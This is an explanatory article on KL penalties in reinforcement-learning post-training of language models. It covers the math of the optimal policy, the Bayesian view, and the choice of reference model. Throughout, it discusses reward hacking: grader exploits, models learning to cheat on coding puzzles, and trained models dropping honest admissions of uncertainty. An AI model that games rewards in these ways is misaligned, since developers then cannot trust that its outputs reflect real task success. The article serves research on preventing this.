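# KL Penalties Toward a Demonstration-Trained Reference Model: Keeping Authored Behavior While Training on Reward

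## Demonstrations, rewards and the penalty that joins them

A KL penalty is a term that developers subtract from the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning. It grows as the model's responses become less like those of a reference model, which stays fixed during training. Developers have often already trained the reference model on written examples of good conduct. The penalty then helps preserve that conduct while training on the reward improves something else, such as accuracy in mathematics or how much human judges like the answers. The name comes from the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

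Demonstrations, rewards and the KL penalty are all used in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining on a large body of text. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, and reinforcement learning researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Post-training changes these probabilities, either by giving the model text to imitate or by scoring text it has produced.

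### Imitating examples and raising a reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is training by imitation. People write responses to a set of prompts, and each training step raises the probability the model assigns to the written response, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose a developer wants a model to admit when it does not know something. Writers answer a few thousand questions, giving plain replies to easy ones and replies like "I'm not sure; my best guess is 1843" to hard ones. The developer controls the wording of the admission, the kinds of question that call for it and what comes after it. Authored behavior is conduct that writers deliberately put into demonstrations in this way.

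Imitation has known weaknesses. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the training loss does not distinguish an invented fact from a harmless choice of synonym, and that it pushes the model to copy poor demonstrations as well as good ones. A model trained only on other people's text can also perform worse when it has to continue its own.

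SFT can also fail in new situations. Chu and colleagues trained models on a visual navigation task with absolute directions (north, east) and then tested them with relative ones (left, right). Lambert reports in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, that reinforcement learning raised accuracy under the changed rule from 80.8% to 91.8%, while SFT cut it to 1.3%. The size of that drop is probably not typical, because models trained on one narrow task may break more easily than models trained on varied demonstrations. The direction of the effect agrees with a summarization result from Stiennon and colleagues, whose policies, trained on human feedback about Reddit posts, summarized news articles almost as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

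In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a scoring rule gives each a number, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score may come from a reward model, a network trained to predict which of several responses people prefer. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The score may also come from a program that checks the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Either way, training covers responses that no writer anticipated, and it increases whatever the score happens to measure.

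If the model that admits uncertainty is trained further with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, "I don't know" earns the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, so guessing earns more than admitting ignorance whenever the model has any chance of being right. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that training on such rewards often worsens calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right. Learned reward models can also encourage overconfidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024), researchers attached different confidence scores to identical responses, and the reward models consistently gave higher rewards to the copy with the higher confidence score, regardless of the response's quality.

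Researchers call the score used in training a proxy reward because it stands in for what the designers want. Reward exploitation, or reward hacking, means raising the proxy reward through behavior the designers did not want; confident guessing is a mild example.

One remedy is to repair the reward. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If a model is right with probability p, its expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), so abstaining is better whenever p is below λ/(1 + λ), which is one half when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. *Beyond Binary Rewards* adds a term that scores the model's stated confidence, which improves calibration. Such repairs suit behaviors that developers have thought to score and are able to score. Demonstrations usually convey much more, including tone, refusals and the handling of contested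 subjects, and few developers have a reliable score for each. A KL penalty is attractive because it needs no list of behaviors and penalizes any departure from the reference. Most of its problems have the same source, since it penalizes wanted changes as well as unwanted ones.

### KL divergence and the objective

The KL divergence of a policy from a reference, written KL(policy || reference), is the average of a log ratio over the responses the policy produces. For each response, the ratio is the probability the policy gives it divided by the probability the reference gives it. The logarithm is natural, so the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

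Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Say that on a certain hard question the reference admits uncertainty 80% of the time and answers confidently 20% of the time. After some reward training the policy admits uncertainty 10% of the time and answers confidently 90% of the time. Then

KL(policy || reference) = 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) ≈ −0.21 + 1.35 ≈ 1.15 nats.

The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them gives about 1.36 nats. In the order used here, the large penalties fall on responses that the policy produces often and the reference produces rarely. If the reference gave confident answers a probability of exactly zero, any policy that gave them a nonzero probability would have an infinite divergence.

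There are too many possible responses to list, so developers estimate the average from samples. As Lambert explains, the trainer generates a response, computes its log-probability under both models and subtracts the reference's value from the policy's. If a response has a log-probability of −40 under the policy and −46 under the reference, that sample contributes 6 nats.

The objective of training is then to maximize, over prompts x and responses y,

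E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(policy || reference),

where r is the reward and β, the coefficient, sets the exchange rate between reward and divergence. In the words of *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, β "prices movement away from the reference distribution." The policy that maximizes the objective is the reference with each response's probability reweighted according to its reward.

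Continuing the invented example, suppose confident answers to the hard question are right 30% of the time, and that admissions of uncertainty earn nothing.

| Policy admits uncertainty | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) | Objective, β = 0.1 | Objective, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (same as reference) | 0.06 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.16 | −0.30 |

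With the smaller coefficient, the most confident of the three policies scores highest, and the authored behavior mostly disappears. With the larger coefficient, the reference scores highest. The calculation would be the same if admitting uncertainty were undesirable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) makes the general point that the penalty limits how much a policy changes but does not determine the direction of the change.

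### Origin of the method, 2016 to 2022

The method predates today's chatbots. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) trained a recurrent network to predict the next note in a melody and froze a copy. They then trained another copy on a reward for following rules of music theory, with a penalty for KL divergence from the frozen one. They also applied the method to strings that encode molecules. They borrowed the mathematics from KL control, a branch of control theory. Earlier projects had used data-trained networks only as starting weights for reinforcement learning, which then overwrote what the networks had learned. Jaques and colleagues wanted to preserve that learning because hand-made rewards "cannot be fully trusted" and data alone can be biased or incomplete.

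*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the penalty to a large pretrained language model, GPT-2, and to rewards learned from human choices. The main reference was a model of ordinary text, so the penalty mostly protected fluency. With a reward for positive sentiment and no penalty, the model produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily." The penalty did not prevent subtler problems. On summarization, models that went straight from pretraining to reward training copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, apparently because labelers checked for copying as a quick test of accuracy. When Ziegler and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on human-written summaries, copying fell to 6% on Reddit and 30% on news. Accuracy also fell. Out of 30 summaries checked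 for each dataset, 11 were accurate on Reddit and 20 on news, compared with 26 and 29 for the copying models. The fine-tuned model kept paraphrasing after reward training, errors included, though the experiment did not isolate how much the penalty contributed to this.

Stiennon and colleagues made the demonstration-trained model the standard reference. They penalized divergence from a model trained on summaries written by Reddit users, both to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those the reward model saw in training, where the scores are meaningful. Under strong optimization, higher scores eventually went with lower human preference. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the recipe from summaries to general conduct in InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.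 About 40 contractors supplied demonstrations and rankings, and the SFT set contained about 13,000 prompts. A KL penalty from the SFT model applied at every token, and one variant also mixed pretraining text into the updates. The stated purpose of the penalty was again to limit over-optimization of the reward model. Keeping authored behavior for its own sake had been close to the aim in 2016, but it had become something of a by-product.

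### Current practice

Preference-based training usually keeps the penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the KL-regularized stage as the mathematical core of RLHF and names the SFT model as the usual reference. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) note in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* that the penalty has drawn the most interest for tasks where a program can't check the answer and reward hacking is a risk.

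Developers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty for reasoning tasks with checkable answers. GRPO, the algorithm behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores several responses to the same prompt against one another, and its original form includes the penalty. In 2025 some researchers argued for dropping it because, as *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes their view, it is needlessly conservative when models reason at length. Two widely used variants, Dr. GRPO and DAPO, have no penalty. Lambert lists more recent recipes without one, among them GLM-5 and the Kimi models from K2 to K3. For TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal, he and his co-authors found that a small penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on no penalty (β = 0). His explanation is that checkable rewards are much harder to over-optimize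 than learned ones, and that in long tool-using tasks the more pressing problem is a mismatch between the policy being updated and the slightly different one that generated the samples.

Some recipes have dropped the penalty, but Mittal and colleagues cite large-scale ones that keep it. When this kind of training includes the penalty, the coefficient tends to be small. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a common value and treats 1 as a stress test. In *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reasoning training at a trillion parameters, removing the penalty made the reward crash, while the run that kept it improved steadily. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) find little consensus across leading open models on even the training objective. They also show that the loss used for earlier Kimi models keeps each update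 near the most recent policy without an explicit penalty. Because this anchor moves with the policy, it can stabilize training without tying the model to its demonstrations.

Most of this argument concerns reward and stability. Whether the reward is hard to cheat has little bearing on behavior that the reward does not score. Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, using a behavior close to the example of the model that admits uncertainty. They used SFT to teach small models to say when their attempt at an arithmetic puzzle had failed, then ran GRPO with a reward for solving the puzzle and no KL penalty. Across 20 runs of the same procedure on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the share of puzzles solved stayed between 34% and 49%, while the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. With the random seed fixed,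 changing only the way the hardware grouped its arithmetic moved the share of admitted failures between 19% and 85%.

The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% of failures for the SFT model to 63% across the runs, and half the runs ended above the SFT model. But the rate varied between runs, so the developer could no longer predict how often the model from a given run would admit failures. The reward was also less neutral toward admissions than it looked. Admissions appear only in failed responses, and GRPO penalizes every token of a failed response when others in its group succeed, although this did not explain the spread between runs.

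Feng and colleagues then added a penalty toward the reference on failed, well-formed responses only. Admissions became much more consistent from run to run. The 1.5-billion-parameter models solved fewer puzzles as a result, while 19 runs at 7 billion parameters showed a small gain. It also mattered how precisely the demonstrations specified a behavior. When SFT taught a stock phrase without any rule for its use, the phrase later appeared in anywhere from none to 90% of responses, depending on the run. When the training examples tied the same phrase to a visible marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training, without any penalty.

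## What the coefficient does to the trained policy

For each prompt, a short formula gives the one policy that maximizes the penalized objective. The formula shows which parts of the reference's behavior survive training on a reward, and how this depends on β. It assumes perfect optimization, which real runs do not achieve. The formula still matters to developers because authored behavior missing from the best policy survives only while training falls short of that policy.

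### Deriving the best policy

Fix a prompt. Write p(y) for the probability that the policy gives to response y, and q(y) for the probability that the reference gives it. The objective is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) ln(p(y)/q(y)),

where the sums run over all possible responses. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) maximizes it with a Lagrange multiplier, the standard way to handle the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. At the maximum,

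r(y) − β ln(p(y)/q(y)) = c,

with the same constant c for every response. The left side is a response's reward, less a charge for how much likelier the policy has made it. If that value were higher for one response than for the others, shifting a little probability toward it would raise the objective, so the policy could not yet be the best one. Solving for p(y) gives

p(y) = q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

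where Z is the sum of q(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy is therefore the reference, with each probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and the total rescaled.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows in one line why no other policy does as well. Call the distribution above t, for target. Substituting it into the objective turns the objective into

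β ln Z − β KL(p || t).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the divergence is zero only when the policy p equals the target distribution t. Training with a KL penalty therefore trains the policy to match t, which the developer has specified, perhaps without noticing, by choosing a reference, a reward and a coefficient.

When β is very large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 for every response, so the target is nearly the same as the reference. As β shrinks toward zero, the target concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the limit is the reference restricted to its correct answers, in their original proportions. But if β is exactly zero, the objective no longer favors the proportions learned from the demonstrations. It gives the same score to every policy that is always correct, including one that repeats a single correct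 answer every time.

### The Bayesian reading

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, pointed out that the formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of some evidence and rescales. The reference is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the best policy is the posterior.

Their derivation starts from an invented event, "this output is optimal". They shift rewards so that none is above zero and give the event probability exp(r(y)) when the output is y. Given that the event occurred, Bayes' rule assigns each output the probability q(y) · exp(r(y)) / Z, and this distribution is the best policy for β = 1. Dividing the reward by β first extends the result to any other coefficient. Reinforcement learning with the penalty then fits a model to this posterior by variational inference,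 a known approximation method. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a compact proof of the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory.

In this Bayesian reading, the coefficient β sets the strength of the evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) compares a weak penalty to treating the observation as absolute truth and a strong one to a modest update. Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β), which has the same effect as receiving the same evidence a second time. A reference reset, in which the current policy replaces the reference partway through training, makes the posterior the new prior and lets the same reward count again.

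The reading also shows that the formula assumes the reward is accurate. The reward serves as evidence about which responses are good, but the formula has no term for uncertainty about the reward itself, so a high score that comes from a flaw in the grader moves the policy exactly as far as an equally high score that was deserved.

Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian view to explain why maximizing reward alone damages language models even when the reward is perfect. Without the KL term, any probability on a response with less than the maximum reward counts as a loss, so variety disappears. They acknowledge that the view offers limited guidance on choosing settings such as the coefficient, and that it does not explain why reward grew roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues.

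### What stays and what moves

Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another cancels Z:

p(y₁)/p(y₂) = q(y₁)/q(y₂) × exp((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) bases most of its analysis on this ratio. Three consequences matter for authored behavior.

Responses with equal reward keep the relative odds that the reference gave them, whatever the coefficient. This is the best theoretical argument for using the penalty to preserve demonstrated behavior. But rewards attach to whole responses, so a behavior can become less common even when the reward doesn't target it. Suppose 80% of the reference's answers have the authored tone and half of those are correct, while 60% of its other answers are correct. If correct answers earn a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, the share with the authored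 tone falls only slightly, to 77%, as β approaches zero. Admissions of ignorance never earn the reward, so their share falls to zero.

The same property is a problem for developers who want more variety than the reference has. GX-Chen and colleagues stress that lowering β never makes a rarer response more likely relative to an equally good common one. Their remedy is to add a bonus to the rarer response's reward, equal to β times the log of the ratio of the common response's probability to the rarer one's under the reference.

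A reward gap of Δ between two responses multiplies the reference model's odds of the better-scoring one over the other by exp(Δ/β). GX-Chen and colleagues give the example of a gap of 0.1 with β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used. If the reference finds the two responses equally likely, the better-scoring one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Only the ratio of reward to coefficient matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten.

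If the reference gives a response zero probability, the trained policy does too, whether or not the response is wanted. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026) note in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* that a target of this form can preserve or reweight only the kinds of behavior already present in the reference. In practice, this doesn't completely rule out unwanted responses, because a language model's output layer assigns every token some probability. Exploits are rare in a good reference, but how rare they are matters less than one might hope.

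### Three responses

Consider a prompt with only three possible responses. The reference gives the authored response a probability of 0.90, an acceptable alternative 0.099 and an exploit 0.001. The authored response and the alternative earn a reward of 1. The exploit earns 3, because of a flaw in the grader. The formula gives these best policies:

| β | Authored response | Acceptable alternative | Exploit | Expected reward | KL from reference (nats) |
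|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 89.4% | 9.8% | 0.7% | 1.01 | 0.008 |
| 0.5 | 85.4% | 9.4% | 5.2% | 1.10 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 | 22.6% | 2.5% | 75% | 2.50 | 4.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 96% | 2.91 | 6.4 |

The penalty keeps the odds of the authored response to the alternative at 9.1 to 1 in every row, even as the probabilities of both responses fall to nearly zero.

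Halving β from 1 to 0.5 adds less than five percentage points to the exploit's share, and halving it again adds seventy. The log of the exploit's odds is −6.9 + 2/β, so the first halving multiplies the odds by e², about 7, and the second by e⁴, about 55. The exploit's share is still small after the first halving, but it has reached 5%, so multiplying the odds by 55 makes the exploit the usual response. Because the log odds rise linearly with 1/β, the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve in 1/β, with almost all of the change in the middle.

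The exploit reaches half of all responses when 2/β = ln 999, at β ≈ 0.29. In general, an exploit with reference probability p and a reward advantage of Δ crosses one half at

β = Δ / ln((1 − p)/p).

Suppose that better demonstrations make the exploit a thousand times rarer in the reference, one response in a million. The crossing point falls only to about 0.145. At β = 0.25, the exploit's share drops from 75% to 0.3%, but halving the coefficient would erase that gain. With the original reference, repairing the grader so that the exploit's advantage shrinks from 2 to 1 would also lower the crossing point to about 0.145.

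Making an exploit rarer in the reference model increases the penalty for using it only logarithmically, because the penalty depends on the logarithm of a probability ratio. If the reference uses the exploit with probability p, a policy that uses it every time has a KL divergence of ln(1/p) from the reference. That is 6.9 nats when p is one in a thousand and 13.8 nats when p is one in a million. The penalty for this policy is β times the divergence, while the reward it gains does not shrink as the exploit becomes rarer in the reference.

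A cleaner reference also makes the change more abrupt. When β is twice its crossing value, the exploit's share is roughly the square root of its reference probability, or about 3% for the one-in-a-thousand exploit and 0.1% for the one-in-a-million exploit. A developer who lowers the coefficient in steps and watches for the exploit therefore gets less warning when the reference is cleaner.

GX-Chen and colleagues checked the same arithmetic in a small simulated problem with two high-reward regions. The region the reference favored had a reward of 0.75, and the less likely one had a reward of 1. They calculated that the preference would change at β ≈ 0.132, and the optimized policy did switch between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

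### The two directions of KL

The derivation uses KL(policy || reference), which averages over the policy's responses and so penalizes the policy for giving responses the reference would not give. KL(reference || policy) instead averages over the reference's responses, so it penalizes the policy for losing responses the reference would give. Many papers call the first "reverse KL" and the second "forward KL", though usage varies.

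Two ways the policy could depart from the reference, using the same three responses, show the difference. In the first, the policy gives the acceptable alternative only once in a million responses and moves the rest of that probability to the authored response. In the second, the policy uses the exploit half the time and leaves the odds between the other two responses unchanged.

| Change | Average over the policy's responses (nats) | Average over the reference's responses (nats) |
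|---|---|---|
| Alternative nearly dropped | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Exploit used half the time | 2.76 | 0.69 |

The usual penalty, KL(policy || reference), increases only slightly when the policy stops producing one of the reference model's alternatives. *ARMOR* (2026) measured KL in both directions during reasoning training that penalized only KL(policy || reference). The policy discarded valid lines of reasoning, KL(reference || policy) rose much higher than the penalized KL, and performance fell.

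One might conclude that a developer who wants to keep authored behavior should swap the direction. The optimum of the swapped objective argues for caution. GX-Chen and colleagues give it as

p(y) = β q(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a number above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-response example, the exploit's share is now about 50% at β = 1, 75% at 0.5 and 90% at 0.2. A bound in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) explains the pattern: all the other responses together can keep at most β(1 − p)/Δ, where p is again the exploit's reference probability. Making the exploit rarer hardly changes this limit, so at these coefficients the cleaner reference gives essentially no protection.

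The swapped penalty is good at keeping old behavior from disappearing. At β = 0.1, the model still gives the authored response about 4.5% of the time, compared with about two times in a million under the usual penalty. For most purposes, though, a model that gives the authored response this rarely has lost it. In this example, the usual penalty is better for keeping an exploit rare, provided that β stays well above the crossing point.

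Supervised fine-tuning also minimizes a divergence that averages over a fixed set of responses, yet it is notorious for erasing earlier behavior. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan explain this with a model that mixes an old behavior and a new one. If the training data contain only the new behavior and the old one has share w in the model, the loss includes the term ln(1/(1 − w)), which is smallest when w is zero. Averaging over the reference's responses instead protects the old behavior because those responses include it. Their favorable result for the usual direction of the divergence also assumes a target that includes the old behavior. In penalized training, β and the reward determine how much of that behavior the target includes.

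Researchers disagree about how much the direction of the KL penalty explains the loss of variety in the trained policy. *ARMOR* attributes the loss of reasoning paths to the "mode-seeking" tendency of KL(policy || reference), which is to fit one cluster of good responses rather than cover them all. GX-Chen and colleagues respond that this intuition comes from models too simple to represent the target, and that a flexible model can match a varied target in either direction. They argue that the target itself usually lacks variety, because of small coefficients and differences in reward or reference probability. The three-response table gives their account limited support, because the alternative shrinks there even under perfect optimization, so a poor fit cannot be the cause. Real models have limited flexibility, however, so the *ARMOR* explanation may still account for part of what happens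 in training.

### Why training stops short of the optimum

Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and training can fail at the approximation even when the target is right. The most basic obstacle is that reinforcement learning can reward only responses the policy has produced, while the formula covers every possible response. If a run samples a thousand responses per step, a one-in-a-thousand exploit appears about once per step, but a one-in-a-million exploit appears only about once per thousand steps, and many runs end before then.

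This gives a clean reference a second benefit, much larger than the logarithmic one. If an exploit is ten times rarer, the expected wait before it is first sampled is ten times longer, at least until other changes in the policy make the exploit more likely. Once it has been sampled, each rewarded sample makes the next one more likely, and the exploit's share of samples can climb quickly.

Discovery also matters in experiments, though the process is less regular than in this calculation. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted different biases in a grader and found that exploitation began anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It began later when the biased behavior rarely coincided with real success at the task and so took more exploration to find. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through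 reinforcement learning alone. A 7-billion-parameter model did so only after supervised fine-tuning, but then reached a higher peak rate of cheating, about 96% compared with 60%.

A model's initial rate of exploiting loopholes is, by itself, a poor predictor of how soon exploitation becomes common. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the samples exploited one. Some models with higher initial rates took longer to reach onset. For the same starting model, onset varied with the order of the prompts, the number of samples per prompt and the learning rate, and it also varied between repeated runs of the same recipe. More samples per prompt led to earlier onset, as one would expect if onset is limited by how long the model takes to discover a loophole.

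Sampling usually leaves the policy closer to the reference than the formula predicts. Limits on what the model can represent may instead lead it to a very different distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* shows this with 27 three-token sequences, nine of them correct, and a policy in which each token depends only on the one before. In a correct sequence, the last token matches the first, so this policy cannot reproduce the target. At β = 0.1, the optimized policy put 97% of its probability on a single correct sequence, although the same kind of model could have come much closer to the target.

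A language model can show a similar collapse on a trivial task. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model equally for answering "1" or "2", so the target policy given by the formula keeps the reference's odds between the two answers. Across a range of coefficients, all but one of the runs with the ordinary penalty settled on a single answer, usually the one the starting model already favored. Authored behavior depends on equally rewarded answers keeping their reference odds, and a real run can fail to preserve those odds even though the target policy does.

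The penalty in the code may also differ from the penalty in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron et al., 2025) shows that a correct sample-based estimate of the divergence can still produce the wrong training signal. Subtracting the sampled log ratio from the reward gives the right gradient on average. Adding the log ratio directly to the loss gives a gradient that averages to zero, because probabilities sum to 1, so the coefficient has no effect on average. In the paper's mathematics training runs, subtracting the log ratio from the reward produced better models on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task, while adding it to the loss caused instability.

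GRPO puts another estimate of the KL in the loss. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, find that once training settles, this penalty acts essentially like KL(reference || policy). GRPO also divides rewards by their spread within each group of samples. The resulting policy therefore does not follow the exponential formula, and Vojnovic and Yun conclude that at the usual β of 0.04 it may mostly reflect the reward. The estimate still uses the policy's own samples, which weakens the protection this KL direction offers in theory. A response that the policy now gives once in a million samples will almost never appear in a batch, so the penalty has little chance to restore it.

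The objective averages only over the prompts used in reinforcement learning, so neither the reward nor the penalty applies directly to other prompts. If the training set is mathematics, for example, this leaves out most questions about values. The policy's behavior on other prompts depends on how changes to shared weights carry over, which the formula does not predict.

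## Choosing the reference model

A KL penalty can preserve only behavior that the reference model already has, yet developers tend to pick the reference by habit. *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) notes that alignment work almost always uses the initial SFT model as the reference, and argues that the field has overlooked this choice. Alternatives include the pretrained base model, other SFT checkpoints, and models that have already had some reinforcement learning. The developer also chooses which weights to start training from and whether to update the reference during training.

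### Base model, SFT model or later model

A base model is usually the wrong reference for keeping authored behavior. Suppose 5% of the base model's answers to hard questions express uncertainty, SFT raises this to 80%, and the reward is the same for uncertain and confident answers. If reinforcement learning starts from the SFT model but penalizes divergence from the base model, the best policy expresses uncertainty in 5% of those answers, so the penalty gradually undoes the SFT. A base reference makes more sense when the aim is to keep the fluency or variety from pretraining, as in the early experiments by Ziegler and colleagues.

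A model that has already had reinforcement learning carries the effects of the earlier reward. Using it as the reference removes the KL penalty on improvements from that stage, but also on any exploits that the earlier reward encouraged. Some evidence for using such a model comes from Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model and has the KL penalty built into its loss. *sDPO* (2024) compared three references for training 7-billion-parameter models: the usual SFT model, a 70-billion-parameter model, and a 7-billion-parameter model that had already had preference training. The third gave the best results. Since it beat a much larger and more capable model, its advantage probably came from the earlier preference training. *Pre-DPO* (2025) also reports gains from replacing the usual reference with a "guiding"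 one.

These gains are in general performance, so they are only weak evidence about whether the model keeps its demonstrated conduct. The SFT model is the natural default reference for preserving that conduct, because it differs from the base model only in what it learned from the demonstrations.

### Which SFT checkpoint

SFT produces a series of checkpoints, and developers commonly keep the one with the lowest validation loss, which best predicts demonstrations held out of training. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Select Before Use*, found that this choice often fails when preference training follows. They attribute the failure to a conflict between imitating demonstrations, which SFT optimizes, and telling better responses from worse ones. For example, two replies that differ only in a date share nearly all their tokens, so a checkpoint can predict such text well and still assign the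 right and wrong replies about the same probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) found that reference models rarely rank preferred responses above rejected ones with high accuracy, even though many had probably been trained on the preferred responses.

Li and colleagues propose RewardRank, a selection rule that estimates how well each checkpoint already agrees with the preference objective, without further training. On Zephyr, a popular open recipe, the selected checkpoint raised the length-controlled win rate by up to 67.6% in relative terms, enough to take a win rate of 10% to about 17%. This win rate measures how often a judge prefers the model's replies to a baseline's, corrected for length. The checkpoint served as both starting point and reference, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from using it as the reference.

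High scores after SFT can also mislead when the later reward checks answers. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports cases in which reinforcement learning after better-scoring SFT led to substantially worse results than reinforcement learning on the base model. Loss on held-out reasoning examples predicted the outcome well, as did the share of problems that a model solves at least once in many attempts. Held-out loss often fails as a predictor in the setting that Li and colleagues studied, probably because preference training needs a model that can rank similar replies, while training on checkable answers needs one that sometimes produces a correct solution.

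Too much SFT can leave a model less able to solve problems during reinforcement learning. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 problems for between 1 and 5.8 passes through the data. They then ran the same GRPO recipe from each checkpoint, with no KL penalty. More SFT raised the share of problems solved on a single attempt before reinforcement learning from 15% to 19%, but lowered the peak share solved within ten attempts during reinforcement learning from 81% to 48%. Entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability, had fallen by nearly half before reinforcement learning began.

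GRPO gets no signal from a group of responses that all earn the same reward. In a group of eight, each succeeding with probability p, this happens with probability (1 − p)⁸ + p⁸, which exceeds one half when p is below 8.3%. By step 200 the most heavily fine-tuned model succeeded only 2% of the time, so about 85% of its groups gave no signal. Something else must have caused the initial decline, because this model started at 19%, where only about a fifth of groups give no signal.

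The result also depends on the model. A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, which started with a success rate of at least 35%, reached almost the same peak from every checkpoint. Even for Qwen, the gap was smaller in a fuller evaluation after training, where the 1.9-pass checkpoint solved 64% of problems within ten attempts and the 5.8-pass checkpoint solved 55%.

Aphale and Liu suggest measuring entropy before reinforcement learning and treating low values as a warning. Their cutoff of 0.18 nats is specific to the Qwen models and imprecise even for them. In the run they used to set it, the checkpoint with 1.9 passes fell below the cutoff but did best in the fuller evaluation, and the one with 3.8 passes was above it but did second worst. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 did not help and lowered the peak for both checkpoints they tried, although they tested only one value on one seed. If the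 reference has lost variety, the penalty does not push the policy to recover it.

These results imply a tradeoff for developers who want to protect authored behavior, because more SFT may establish the demonstrated conduct more firmly but can leave less for reinforcement learning to improve. To ease this tradeoff, a developer could start reinforcement learning from a lightly fine-tuned checkpoint and use a more thoroughly trained one as the reference, though the KL penalty would then be nonzero from the first step.

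### What the starting checkpoint does by itself

In theory the starting checkpoint does not affect the best policy under a KL penalty. It does affect the route that training takes, and with no penalty it can affect which of several equally good behaviors the model ends up with. Geodesic, an AI safety organization in Cambridge, England, illustrated this in July 2026 with a toy model. A policy chooses among three actions, each with an adjustable score, and the probabilities depend on the scores. Under plain policy gradient, the score of an action changes at a rate of

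(probability of the action) × (its reward − the policy's average reward).

When two actions share the highest reward, the second factor is the same for both, so the score of the more likely action rises faster, which makes that action even more likely. Geodesic proves that the ratio of its probability to the other's keeps rising as long as the policy also has a worse action available.

Take a policy that fails 80% of the time, succeeds in the authored way 12% of the time and succeeds in some other way 8% of the time. Success earns 1 either way, and failure earns 0. Solving the equations gives the following path:

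| Success rate | Authored share of successes |
|---|---|
| 20% (start) | 60% |
| 50% | 65% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 99% | 89% |

If the starting shares were reversed, the authored behavior would shrink from 40% of successes to 11%, even though the reward never counted against it. Under a KL penalty, however, the best policy keeps the same odds between the two behaviors as the reference.

A good starting policy gives weaker protection against an exploit that earns more reward. Geodesic considers a model that can honestly solve 80% of its tasks, so honest attempts earn 0.8 on average, and a hack that always earns 1. If the hack is rare enough at the start, the policy learns the honest approach first. With more training it moves to the hack, and in the exact-gradient version of the model it always converges to the highest-reward action. A KL penalty can change where the policy ends up. If the reference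 hacks 1% of the time and otherwise makes honest attempts, any penalty coefficient above about 0.044 keeps hacking below half of responses at the optimum.

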